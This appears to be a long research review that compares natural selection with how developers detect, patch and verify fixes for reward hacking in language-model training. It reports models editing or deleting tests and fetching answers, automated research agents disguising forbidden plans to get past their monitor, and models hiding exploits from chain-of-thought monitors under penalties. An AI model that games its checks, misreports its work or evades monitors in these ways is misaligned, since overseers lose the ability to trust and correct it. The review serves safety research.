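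The important difference is whether the test is the outcome itself or a measurement of it. People who breed animals can also select them by a measurement. In their experiment with spider mites, Mortier and Bonte chose parents by which leaf each female was on after 24 hours. A female that fed on cucumber for most of that time and moved to tomato just before the count would have been recorded as preferring tomato.

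### Harm that leaves reproduction unchanged

An animal cannot fake reproduction, but reproduction does not measure welfare, since an animal can leave many young and spend its life in fear or pain. A preference that makes an animal's life worse will persist if it does not change the number of surviving descendants. Selection also does little about harm that is rare or comes late in life.

Natural selection cannot act on a preference that has not yet affected behaviour. A taste for a poison that does not exist does not harm an animal, so selection starts to remove the taste only when the poison appears and animals begin to die from eating it.

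Developers can respond in all of these cases. OpenAI removed a reward for mentioning goblins, though the habit did little harm. Anthropic used a simulation to find out, without a real attack, which of its models would attack Hugging Face.

Natural selection has no preferences that it could fail to specify, but developers have to decide what counts as harm and then look for it. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that designers often do not fully understand their own preferences. For example, if the designer of a self-driving car punishes crashes and rewards arrival, the car may drive on the shoulder of the road because the reward does not penalize it. The designer never wanted this but discovers the omission only by watching the car.

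### Blind variation and foresight

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, warn against describing evolution as a search, since people usually search for something they already have in mind. In their account, variants arise at random, and survival to reproductive age decides which ones remain. This is a simplification, because selection also favours an animal with ten surviving young over one with two. But neither survival nor the number of young depends on what the population will need later. At Schneider's Meadow, for example, selection removed the preference that the butterflies would soon need again.

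Developers, by contrast, can sometimes predict an exploit's spread. A simulator called SimHack predicts when hacking will take over in a training run. For each exercise, it tracks the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. At every step it draws simulated attempts from those probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities to reflect what the model would have learned from them. A hack on one exercise can make hacks on others more likely.

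Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. They then gave it examples of how the larger model behaved before training, but none of that model's training runs, and used it to predict onset under eight training plans. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11% on average, less than half the error of an estimate from five real runs. Both methods had no error on one plan, which used a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step), probably because none of its runs reached onset. Without that plan, the average error is 13% for the simulator and 27% for the estimate from real runs.

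The simulator also helped the researchers choose four orders of exercises that seemed likely to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 97% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones, including a random order. The model also solved slightly more exercises honestly before it began hacking. The researchers were therefore able to change the training plan before the larger model learned the exploit. However, they already knew both loopholes and had a way to detect each, and the better orders only delayed the exploit without closing the loophole.

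A process without foresight can still be fast. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of the immune system, which varies its antibodies partly at random. Cells whose antibodies happen to fit an invader multiply, so an animal can respond within its own lifetime to a substance that none of its ancestors encountered. Natural selection usually takes longer to change a reward because each trial lasts a generation.

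### Evolving rewards in simulation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated animals could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Each animal had two small neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The action network chose where to move. The evaluation network provided the animal's reward by scoring how good its situation was. Learning strengthened the last action if the score rose from one step to the next and weakened it if the score fell.

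The animals inherited starting weights for both networks, but only the action network changed during life. The animals received no fitness score. They looked for food, avoided carnivores, reproduced if they had enough energy, and died. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive more successfully than either did alone.

For *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation because the original paper left out many settings and did not report how uncertain its results were. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of animal and stopped each trial after 2,000 steps if any animals were still alive.

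| Kind of animal | Average steps survived by the population | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |

The combination again did best, but by only 61 steps over learning alone. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement. The short trials may be one reason, since selection needs many generations and most populations died out before it could have much effect. The extra 61 steps also don't measure the effect of better rewards alone, because evolution changed the inherited action network too.

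Niekum (2010) tested the evolution of rewards more directly in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. He used a problem from Singh and colleagues in which an agent has to find food and water in different corners of a grid and cannot eat while it is thirsty. The agent's fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry. Niekum evolved small programs that calculated a reward from the agent's situation, and judged each program by the fitness of agents that learned from it across many worlds.

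The evolved rewards gave higher fitness than both the fitness-based reward and the best reward that Singh and colleagues had found by systematic trial. Evolution slowed only a little when Niekum added up to four irrelevant random numbers to the information that the programs could use. Singh and colleagues had left open whether mutation and selection could find a useful proxy, and in this small problem they could. But a program measured fitness here, and if it had counted some hungry steps by mistake, evolution would have favoured rewards that led agents to those steps.

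Sorg's dissertation describes a method that estimates how a small change to each part of the reward would affect the designer's score, then adjusts the reward to improve that score while the agent is still learning. The method does not depend on random variation, and it can correct a reward without any explanation of what was wrong.

In *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, Bailey (2024) simulates creatures whose experience affects what their young inherit. Each creature inherits from its mother a weight for each part of the reward and an expectation of how much reward that part will bring. It updates both from its own experience and passes the new versions on to its young. A cockroach that learns to avoid a smell, by contrast, does not change its genes for taste. The simulated population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial reward had favoured, without anyone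 calculating a fitness score. But Bailey wrote the rule by which the creatures revised their rewards, so the process still relied on a designer's idea of how experience should change a reward.

Natural selection and developers may never finish revising a reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises the agent's fitness. An animal's fitness depends partly on the other animals around it, whose rewards are also evolving, so evolution may have no fixed reward to settle on. Developers face a similar problem when a more capable model finds a loophole that earlier models had missed.

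### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. The agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8 in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, worked on ten failures, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and reward hacking. A few months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced several such failures with little human help.

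For each failure, four agents survey the published research, including work on why the failure arises. Five other agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method, writes a description and submits its code to a monitor. If the monitor approves the code, the agent trains a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scores the model on three to five tests and reports the result to all five agents, which can build on the most successful methods.

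As in natural selection, the process tries many variants, about 150 for each failure, and the agents use a score to choose which ones to develop further. But the proposals are not random. Of those meant to reduce excessive agreement, 98% used the same published technique, in which the model learns from its own answers that do not simply agree with the user. When the researchers removed the survey for this failure, the improvement fell from 29% to 21% of the distance to a perfect score. They ran each version only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

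According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points for a method to be rejected. In all ten cases, the chosen method passed but made the model worse at following instructions, and in five of them the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. A moderate loss did not affect whether a method passed, much as suffering that does not affect reproduction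 is not selected against. But the researchers could see these losses because they examined the scores themselves.

Automated researchers can also try to influence the process that judges them, which a mutation cannot do. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a final result. These figures include only cheating the monitor recognised. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most cases because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

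Even without cheating, the highest of 150 scores is probably partly due to luck. This is one reason to be cautious about the finding that the best automated methods did better than the ideas of 28 human researchers. Another is that the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

In a test closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, while the released version closed 72%. Repairs could become much faster. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning, when a model might learn new exploits.

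### Whether developers also just select

A sceptic could argue that ordinary developers work the same way as these agents. They try several changes, keep whichever passes their tests, and explain its success afterwards. Some of the record supports this. Anthropic never found a single cause for Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence, but it could still compare versions of the model's training and see which scored best.

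Developers can sometimes find the cause of a fault, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to one reward by comparing outputs for the same tasks. They can then fix the fault even where it hasn't yet appeared. If a developer discovers that a model has copied a bug fix from a software project's later history, she can remove the later history from every project in the training set, including those where no model has looked at it. Selection, however, removes a harmful preference only in populations where animals with that preference leave fewer young.

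Developers can also act before harm spreads, by rejecting a faulty environment before training or by testing a model before release. They still use tests to decide whether to keep a repair, but a diagnosis, if correct, lets them choose better repairs and apply them to cases they have not tested.

Automation could make such mistakes harder to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but dangerously misleading safety assessments, even without trying to sabotage the work. Much research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend, involves tasks that are hard to check. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks, because their agents need a test to improve against. Developers still need another way to notice failures that are too new or too rare to have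 a test.

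## Whether patches remove exploits or hide them

After developers patch an exploit, they usually detect it less often. The patch may have worked, but the model may instead have switched to a different exploit or still be using the old one in a form that the monitor misses.

Removal means the model no longer earns reward from the exploit or from a substitute for it. Displacement means the model switches from a blocked exploit to a different one. Concealment means the model continues an exploit in a form that the detector in use misses.

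Suppose a model deletes the tests that its program fails, and developers respond by locking the test files. The patch has removed the exploit if the model then writes working programs, but has replaced it with another if the model starts looking up the answers. Developers could instead leave the files unlocked and reduce the reward whenever a monitor finds that the model's chain of thought contains a plan to delete tests. That patch has hidden the exploit if the model goes on deleting tests without writing about it.

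### When an undetected exploit pays

A penalty can favour concealment, as an example with invented numbers shows. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. An exploit always passes the tests, earning 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor detects it. The monitor detects the open form of the exploit 90% of the time but a variant only 10% of the time.

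| Kind of attempt | Average reward, loophole open | Average reward, loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Open exploit | 0.1 | 0 |
| Variant | 0.9 | 0 |

While the loophole is open, the penalty makes the open exploit less rewarding than honest work, but the variant still earns three times as much as honest work. In general, let h be the average reward for honest work and d the probability that the monitor detects an exploit. The exploit then earns 1 − d on average, and it beats honest work when

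1 − d > h, which is the same as d < 1 − h.

If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time (h = 0.3), the monitor has to detect more than 70% of exploits before honest work earns more reward on average than exploiting. That threshold falls to 20% if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, and rises to 99% if they succeed only 1% of the time.

Developers can also penalize detected exploits. If a detected exploit receives a reward of −c instead of 0, honest work has the higher expected reward when d > (1 − h)/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 lowers the required detection rate from 70% to 35%. The penalty would have to exceed 6 to make the variant less rewarding than honest work.

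Larger penalties also take more reward away from honest work that the monitor wrongly flags. If the monitor flags 5% of honest successes, a penalty of 6 cuts the average reward for honest work from 0.3 to about 0.2. The variant still averages 0.3, so it again earns more than honest work.

Closing the loophole makes the exploit fail in both forms, whatever the monitor detects. Honest work then earns more reward than the exploit, as long as it sometimes succeeds. This holds only for that loophole, and the original condition still applies to any other exploit the model finds.

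A penalty can seem to work for a while even when the variant will eventually take over. Suppose that out of every 1,000 attempts the model makes at the start, 500 are honest, 499 are open exploits, and one uses the variant. Each training step multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by e^(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

| Training step | Honest attempts | Exploits of both forms | Exploits that the monitor detects |
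|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 50 | 71% | 29% | 24% |
| 100 | 51% | 49% | 10% |
| 150 | 6% | 94% | 10% |

Percentages are shares of all attempts. The model really improves for the first 50 steps, because the open exploit declines while the variant is still rare. By step 150 almost every attempt is an exploit, but a developer who watches only the monitor sees detections fall from 45% to 10% and stay there. The variant spreads by the same arithmetic as a rare allele.

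A model can conceal an exploit without intending to, as in this example, where the model has no information about the monitor. A more capable model could infer that a monitor exists and try to avoid it, but the developer would see the same fall in detections. Natural selection does not have this weakness because it does not rely on a detector.

### Penalties on the chain of thought

The best-known evidence of concealment comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025). The researchers gave agents small software projects in which some tests failed, and rewarded them for making every test pass. The agents could edit the tests, although they were instructed not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed only because of such edits.

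Without a penalty, the agents cheated more and more often and usually wrote their plan in the chain of thought. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only this reasoning was detecting nearly all the cheating.

The researchers then trained an agent that received the reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This agent found honest solutions more often than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor detected almost none of this cheating. In a typical case, the agent wrote about reasonable ways to solve the problem and then edited a test to make the test pass.

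The penalty helped early in training. At different points in training, the researchers sampled up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. In the early stages, the agent trained with the penalty gave honest solutions more often than the agent trained without it, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the other agent's stayed low. The researchers could see this change because they had an independent measure of cheating, which developers usually lack.

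The exploits in this experiment were simple, and a monitor that also read the agent's actions could have detected them. But actions alone are often not enough. During the training of a more advanced model, Baker and colleagues found that a monitor that read only actions detected 60% of cases of two widespread exploits, while one that also read the chain of thought detected 95%. Developers who penalise what a model writes in its reasoning therefore risk losing their most useful evidence.

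A later experiment by Tencent researchers suggests that a model can sometimes evade a monitor even when the monitor also reads the program. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) first trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 exploits. They then gave it 160 steps of reinforcement learning on 256 software projects, which contained eight kinds of loophole.

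In one version, a larger language model monitored each attempt by reading all of it, including the reasoning and the program, and any attempt it flagged received no reward. Exploits made up 39.6% of all attempts during training, compared with 36.9% without any defence. After step 67, the monitor detected fewer than 1% of the exploits.

The model's reasoning increasingly described exploits as routine engineering. Among attempts that passed the tests, the share in which the program matched the reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. When the researchers removed the explanatory comments from the same programs, the monitor detected many more of the exploits, which were evident in the code but which the comments had disguised.

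A model's reasoning can also fail to reveal an exploit when training does not penalise revealing one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training in which nothing rewarded concealment, yet a monitor that read the models' reasoning could still miss exploits in their code. A mismatch between reasoning and code therefore does not prove that a penalty caused it. In the experiments by OpenAI and Tencent, the comparison with unpenalised training suggests that the penalty was the cause.

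### Penalties that reduced hacking

Other researchers have found that penalties work well. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also received the program that checked its answer, and could earn the reward by changing that program or the puzzle.

The researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which around 1.2% happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, one seven-billion-parameter model cheated in more than 96% of its final answers. Penalties brought the rate below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model's honest performance continued to improve.

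The penalties also reduced cheating on tasks the model had not trained on. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests fell as the penalty increased, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and from 14% to 3% on harder problems from the website LeetCode.

A simple file comparison can detect every exploit in this puzzle, because the model has to change something it should have left alone. No explanation the model writes can alter the result. With perfect detection, the largest penalty (0.75) reduces the reward for an exploit to 0.25, so honest work has a higher expected reward once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

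Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, tested penalties for hacking with both perfect and imperfect detectors. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems and left a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. After training without a defence, it hacked 79% of new problems. With a penalty and a perfect detector, it hacked almost none. It also solved more problems honestly than a model trained with the loophole closed, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

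They then made the detector wrong at random 10% of the time. One of three training runs still learned the exploit, and the average rate of hacking across the three was 15%. The rewards in that run show why. Every properly formatted answer earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. The penalty took away the 3 when the detector flagged an exploit, so exploits averaged

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

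Most honest attempts failed and received 0.5. Exploits received more than that on average, even though the detector caught 90% of them. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 would have reduced the average for exploits to −0.1, but they warn that it would also have punished honest work more severely when the detector flagged it by mistake.

Lu and colleagues' results depend heavily on what the detector examines. The defences in their table below are penalties, the removal of flagged tasks or attempts, and repairs to the environment. The last two columns come from 120 new projects whose loopholes the researchers left open. The final column gives the share of these projects that the model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

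| Defence | Exploits during training | Exploits on new projects | New projects solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, monitor reads only code | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, detector checks what the code does | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Dropping flagged projects | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
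| Repairing projects during training | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Repairing projects late | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

The same language model was the monitor for the first two penalties. Once the monitor could no longer read the reasoning or the comments, the penalty almost eliminated exploits. The monitor also became more likely to mistake unusual valid programs for exploits, and it wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. Because exploits had become so rare, it penalised about 86 valid solutions for every exploit it caught.

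False alarms did even more damage when the researchers dropped every project in which the detector flagged an attempt. The model made 16 attempts each time it was given a project, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of valid attempts has a 56% chance of flagging at least one of 16. By step 55, the researchers had dropped 251 of their 256 projects, and the model kept hacking.

### A temporary retreat

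A model can temporarily stop using an exploit even when nobody has patched anything. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models went through the same three stages in each of five repeated runs.

For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed some of the new checks. The exploit brought little reward, and the models switched to trying to solve the problems. They solved few of them, and after about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that their programs always passed, and the exploit became their main behavior.

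A developer who had introduced a patch at step 10 and checked the results at step 20 could easily have credited the patch with the improvement.

Wu and Tang traced the return of the exploit to a shortage of honest rewards. When they used easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, but the other model, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. They also limited how many correct solutions the models could learn from at each step, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the exploit came back. This agrees with the condition 1 − d > h, because a low h favors an exploit even when it often fails.

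Wu and Tang also tried a penalty based on another language model's judgement. It lowered the rate of hacking from 99.9% to 31.6% in one model and from 78.9% to 23.6% in the other. Their own method reduces the reward for attempts in which the model's internal activity strongly shows a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. It lowered the rates more, to 24.9% and 15.1%. The final rates count changes to the tests, so a model could not lower them just by misleading the judge.

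### Blocked routes and new ones

If a patch closes a loophole, the exploit that used it cannot continue in hidden form, but the task may have other loopholes. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how this affected a language model that Alibaba's Qwen team was training to program. Many of the training tasks were real bugs with published fixes, so the team removed the later history and the link to the online original from its copy of each project.

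Later in training, the model found many other ways to reach the published fixes, including reconnecting the project to its online source and downloading the material separately. The team kept internet access because programming agents need it to install software and read documentation, but it blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with certain words for network access, and told the model that the action was forbidden.

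The team reports that this "effectively" eliminated the hacking, based on its own inspection of the model's attempts. It does not say how many exploits there were before and after the change, or how many attempts it inspected. The rule matches commands by their wording, so it may miss other ways to get the same information.

It is also unclear how much of this was displacement. The team links the new exploits to the model's growing ability, and a more capable model might have found them even if the original route had stayed open. The team would have needed a second run without the first patch to separate the two explanations.

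Agents can also have several routes to the same answer. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a training run in which agents obtained the original source code from a project's history, its online copy, and published software packages. The developers blocked network access except to a list of approved services. This also stops routes that nobody has thought of, as long as no approved service provides the answer. It is stricter than the Qwen team's approach and may prevent some legitimate work.

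Xiaomi's MiMo developers lessened that drawback by preparing in advance the software that a project needs, so that agents can work offline. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that they also removed stored files that might contain solutions, then had an agent search the repaired environments for exploits again.

Baker and colleagues used two widespread exploits to compare monitors. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Each exploit became much rarer soon after OpenAI's developers fixed the bug that allowed it.

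Baker and colleagues note that if developers fix only the loopholes their monitor detects, the exploits it misses remain available, and further training could slowly strengthen them. The researchers had found no evidence of this effect. It would be much weaker than the effect of a direct penalty, because the monitor does not change the reward for any single attempt, but it could build up over many rounds of repair.

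### Repairs during training

Lu and colleagues designed their repair method to avoid rewarding concealment. An attempt that reveals a loophole keeps its reward, and the researchers use that attempt to repair the project for later ones. Their detector checks what the program does, such as whether it changes a protected file or fails when it runs in a clean copy of the project, and does not use the model's explanations.

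When the detector flags an attempt, another language model proposes a repair. An automated check accepts the repair only if the task has not changed, the exploit no longer works, and known correct solutions still pass. This guards against false alarms, because a repair that blocks an honest solution will normally block the known solutions too. False alarms led to 448 proposed repairs in two of the training runs, and the check rejected all of them.

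With this method, the model solved 46.7% of the new projects honestly, compared with 38.3% when the same detector triggered a penalty. Both methods reduced exploits on those projects to zero. The repairs helped the model learn more from honest work, but the experiment gives no evidence that they suppressed exploits better than an accurate penalty did.

Repairs before training helped only when they covered most projects. When the researchers had a language model examine each project separately, it fixed nine of the 256, and exploits still made up 37.2% of attempts. When they copied successful repairs to similar projects, they fixed 192, and exploits fell to 0.05% of attempts.

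Late repairs gave a very different result. The researchers began repairing a model's projects after it had learned to hack under the penalty on its reasoning. Within two steps, the rate of successful exploits in training fell from 88.3% to zero. After 80 steps, the model still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts at new projects with open loopholes, slightly more than the model trained without any defence. A model is unlikely to lose a habit in two steps, so the repairs had probably just stopped the exploits from working and left the policy mostly unchanged.

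Beigi and colleagues' model also resumed hacking when they restored its faulty reward. In both cases, the hacking rate in the repaired environment did not predict what the model would do when it encountered a loophole again.

Some loopholes remain even when a model cannot change the tests. Lu and colleagues prepared another 32 projects with locked tests, but gave each only two or three test cases. In one project, the correct answer to both test cases was 1. The model found a simple rule that fitted both and returned 1 for a whole family of numbers, including some for which that answer was wrong.

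Further restrictions on access repaired none of these projects, but the researchers repaired 30 of them by adding test cases. In a separate training run, adding tests as problems appeared reduced the rate of answers that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones from 22.3% to 2.1%. These answers may not all have been exploits because, as Khalifa and colleagues note, a genuine attempt with an ordinary mistake can produce the same result.

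Lu and colleagues' study had 20 training runs across nearly as many conditions, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated them. Large differences, such as 0% against 85.7%, are much less likely to be chance than the few points separating the better methods.

### Instructions and later safety training

The simplest response to an exploit is to tell the model not to use it. In experiments with four models, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found that this delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. The models' reasoning often presented the exploits as measures against hacking. When the researchers questioned one model, it could still identify the methods as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

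Prohibitions can also reduce honest work. When Khalifa and colleagues told their model not to change the tests, hacking fell faster than under penalties. But with a strict instruction, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether, and with a milder one it solved only about 40%. A developer who measured only hacking would have preferred the instruction to the penalty.

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach and instructs the model to use the exploit during training. Khalifa and colleagues found that two models exploited the loophole in nearly all attempts with the instruction present and in almost none after its removal. But Wong and colleagues found that some of their models rarely hacked after its removal, while others hacked almost all the time. The instruction that protected best also reduced honest performance the most.

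Even when inoculation prompting succeeds, the model has learned the exploit and uses it when the instructions call for it, so the exploit has not been removed. This may be harmless if nobody gives such an instruction again, but a later request could resemble one by accident. Dubiński and colleagues' warning about misbehaviour limited to certain contexts applies here.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar limit to later safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model at Anthropic on real programming environments that it could exploit. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, the resulting misbehaviour spread well beyond programming exercises and included cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code. After standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, the model behaved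 well in tests that resembled those conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

This can happen even with perfect monitoring, because the tests may include few or none of the contexts in which the model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in 40% of agent tasks and never in conversation, a test set of 5% agent tasks and 95% conversations will show an overall misbehavior rate of only 2%. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported better results from more varied safety training, inoculation prompting, and preventing the reward hacking.

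### Why the results differ

The results on penalties conflict partly because the detectors differed. OpenAI's monitor read only the chain of thought, which the agent could change without changing its exploit. Khalifa and colleagues compared files, so their model could avoid detection only by leaving the protected parts alone, which meant giving up the exploit.

A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a penalty will work. Wong and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it was right only about half the time during training. It still detected about 85% to 95% of the exploits, and the penalty gave some protection. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, which reduced how much honest programming the model being trained learned. A detector based on that model's internal activity was 80% accurate, and the model didn't learn to hack in any of the runs that used this detector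 with a penalty. The detector with random errors was 90% accurate but failed in one of three runs.

Random errors do not give a model any particular exploit to learn, so that failure came from the size of the rewards. Other detectors make consistent mistakes, which training can strengthen. In Wong and colleagues' runs where the model learned to hack despite a judge or an internal detector, detection accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one of these runs, the model's answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. There were too few runs to show that the model was learning to evade the detectors.

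The strength of optimisation matters because a model needs time to find a form of exploit that the detector misses and learn to use it. OpenAI's penalty helped early in training and failed later. Wong and colleagues trained a small model for 200 steps and turned off its chain of thought to save money. Their results show that penalties can work under those conditions, but not what would happen with a more capable model or much longer training.

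Exploits are also more likely when honest solutions are scarce, as Deng and colleagues suggested. In Lu and colleagues' run without defences, early hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard projects as on easy ones. Developers can also encourage honest solutions by changing the examples the model imitates before reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the imitation data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any of the other remedies.

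Whether a model hacks does not depend only on whether loopholes are open. In Lu and colleagues' study, penalties based only on the code left every loophole open, but they began before the model had come to rely on exploits, and the model used none on the new projects. The late repairs closed the loopholes in training after the model had come to rely on them, and it returned to exploits wherever they still worked.

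## How to check that a patch worked

After a patch, developers usually look first at how often their monitor flags the exploit. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, then

flagged rate = true rate × share of exploits that the monitor catches.

Suppose the monitor flagged 10% of attempts before the patch and flags 1% afterwards. If it caught 90% of exploits both times, the true exploit rate fell from about 11% (0.10/0.90) to about 1.1% (0.01/0.90), and the patch removed most of the problem. But if the monitor now catches only 10% of exploits, the same flag rates mean that the true rate is still 10% (0.01/0.10), only about a tenth lower than before.

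Developers can't assume that a monitor will keep catching the same share of hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. A penalty can lower the share by encouraging the model to hide its hacks, as in OpenAI's experiment. The most direct test is to check the work itself, without relying on the monitor.

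### Scoring with hidden tests

Developers can score the model's work with tests they have never used in training. *SpecBench* (2026) applies this idea to 30 programming tasks, which range from a short program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. Each task has validation tests and held-out tests, and *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. A program that passes 95% of the validation tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 percentage points.

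A successful patch should narrow the gap between the validation and held-out pass rates. If the gap narrows because the held-out pass rate rises, the model is doing more of the intended work. If it narrows only because the validation pass rate falls, the exploit no longer earns reward, but the model may not have learned to do anything better.

The scoring program also has to be inaccessible to the agent. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each task has two scorers. The agent can read the first and, in some tasks, edit it. The second runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result on data the agent cannot obtain, so edits to the first scorer do not affect the second.

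Some failures on hidden tests are ordinary mistakes rather than hacks. Such mistakes accounted for many of the apparent hacks in one training run described in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. To tell the two apart, developers can read some of the failures, or compare the gap between visible and hidden test scores with the same gap in a model trained without the loophole. If they have tried many patches and kept the one with the best hidden score, they also need a fresh set of tests, because that score may be partly luck.

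Even tests that the agent never sees can accept wrong work. To check for this, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran submissions and a reference fix (a known solution to the same problem) on inputs written by a language model. Rajan counts a submission as an exploit if it passes the task's tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. This definition is broader than usual because it includes honest mistakes.

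One part of the audit covers 873 recorded attempts from the data used to train an existing programming agent. The agent's developers had kept each attempt because it passed the tests. After Rajan left out submissions identical to the reference fix, 19.4% of the rest gave a different result from the reference on a case that the task description mentions. One of these submissions checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned the answers from a prewritten table.

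Rajan treats 19.4% as an upper limit on the share of wrong fixes, because many differences were harmless, such as listing the same items in another order. In 15 of the harmless cases, the submission followed the task description more closely than the reference did. Two language models reviewed the differences, and no person checked their verdicts. The first model judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong. Both agreed that 6.4% were wrong, and 10.5% were wrong according to at least one of them.

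### Searching for loopholes before training resumes

Hidden tests show what a model has already done. Before training resumes, developers can also tell a capable agent to cheat in the repaired environments, to look for exploits the model has not yet found.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a search of this kind on 1,860 tasks from five collections that test agents on the command line. Three leading models tried to cheat without seeing the program that scored them, and they succeeded in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, one of the best-known collections, they succeeded in 47 of 89. They often found several exploits for the same task, so the search has to continue after each repair.

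According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's developers gave a "hack agent" examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from stored files, and asked it to look for new ones in the environments for the MiMo models. It found many that had never appeared in training and that the existing clean-up did not prevent. The developers blocked these and ran the agent again, repeating the process as it revealed further weaknesses, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

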